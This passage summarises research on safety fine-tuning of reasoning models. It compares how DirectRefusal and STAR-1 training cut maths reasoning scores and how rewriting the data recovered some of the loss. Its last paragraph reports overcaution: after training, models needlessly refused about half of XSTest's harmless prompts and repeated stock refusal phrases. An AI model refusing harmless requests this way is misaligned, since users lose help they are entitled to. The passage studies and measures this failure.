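| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning on two datasets but little on STAR-1. Rewriting DirectRefusal also helped a 32-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after SFT on the original data but only to 60.1% on the rewritten data. The results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models became safest when trained on pairs of their own answers.

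STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's scores by 17 points on average but hardly affected the models in *Beyond SFT*. The training settings may explain much of the difference, because Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as *Beyond SFT* did. They also cut off answers in the reasoning tests at 5,000 tokens, which penalises a model that produces longer reasoning, while *Beyond SFT* allowed 32,000.

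Some of the lost points may come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. After SFT on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 data, s1.1-7B needlessly refused about half of XSTest's harmless prompts, whereas it had refused none before training. Xie and colleagues found that the models kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they say is why the models' maths answers shared so little wording with the original model's. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety rate from 38.3% to 89.3% and caused nearly as many needless refusals as training on the full thousand.
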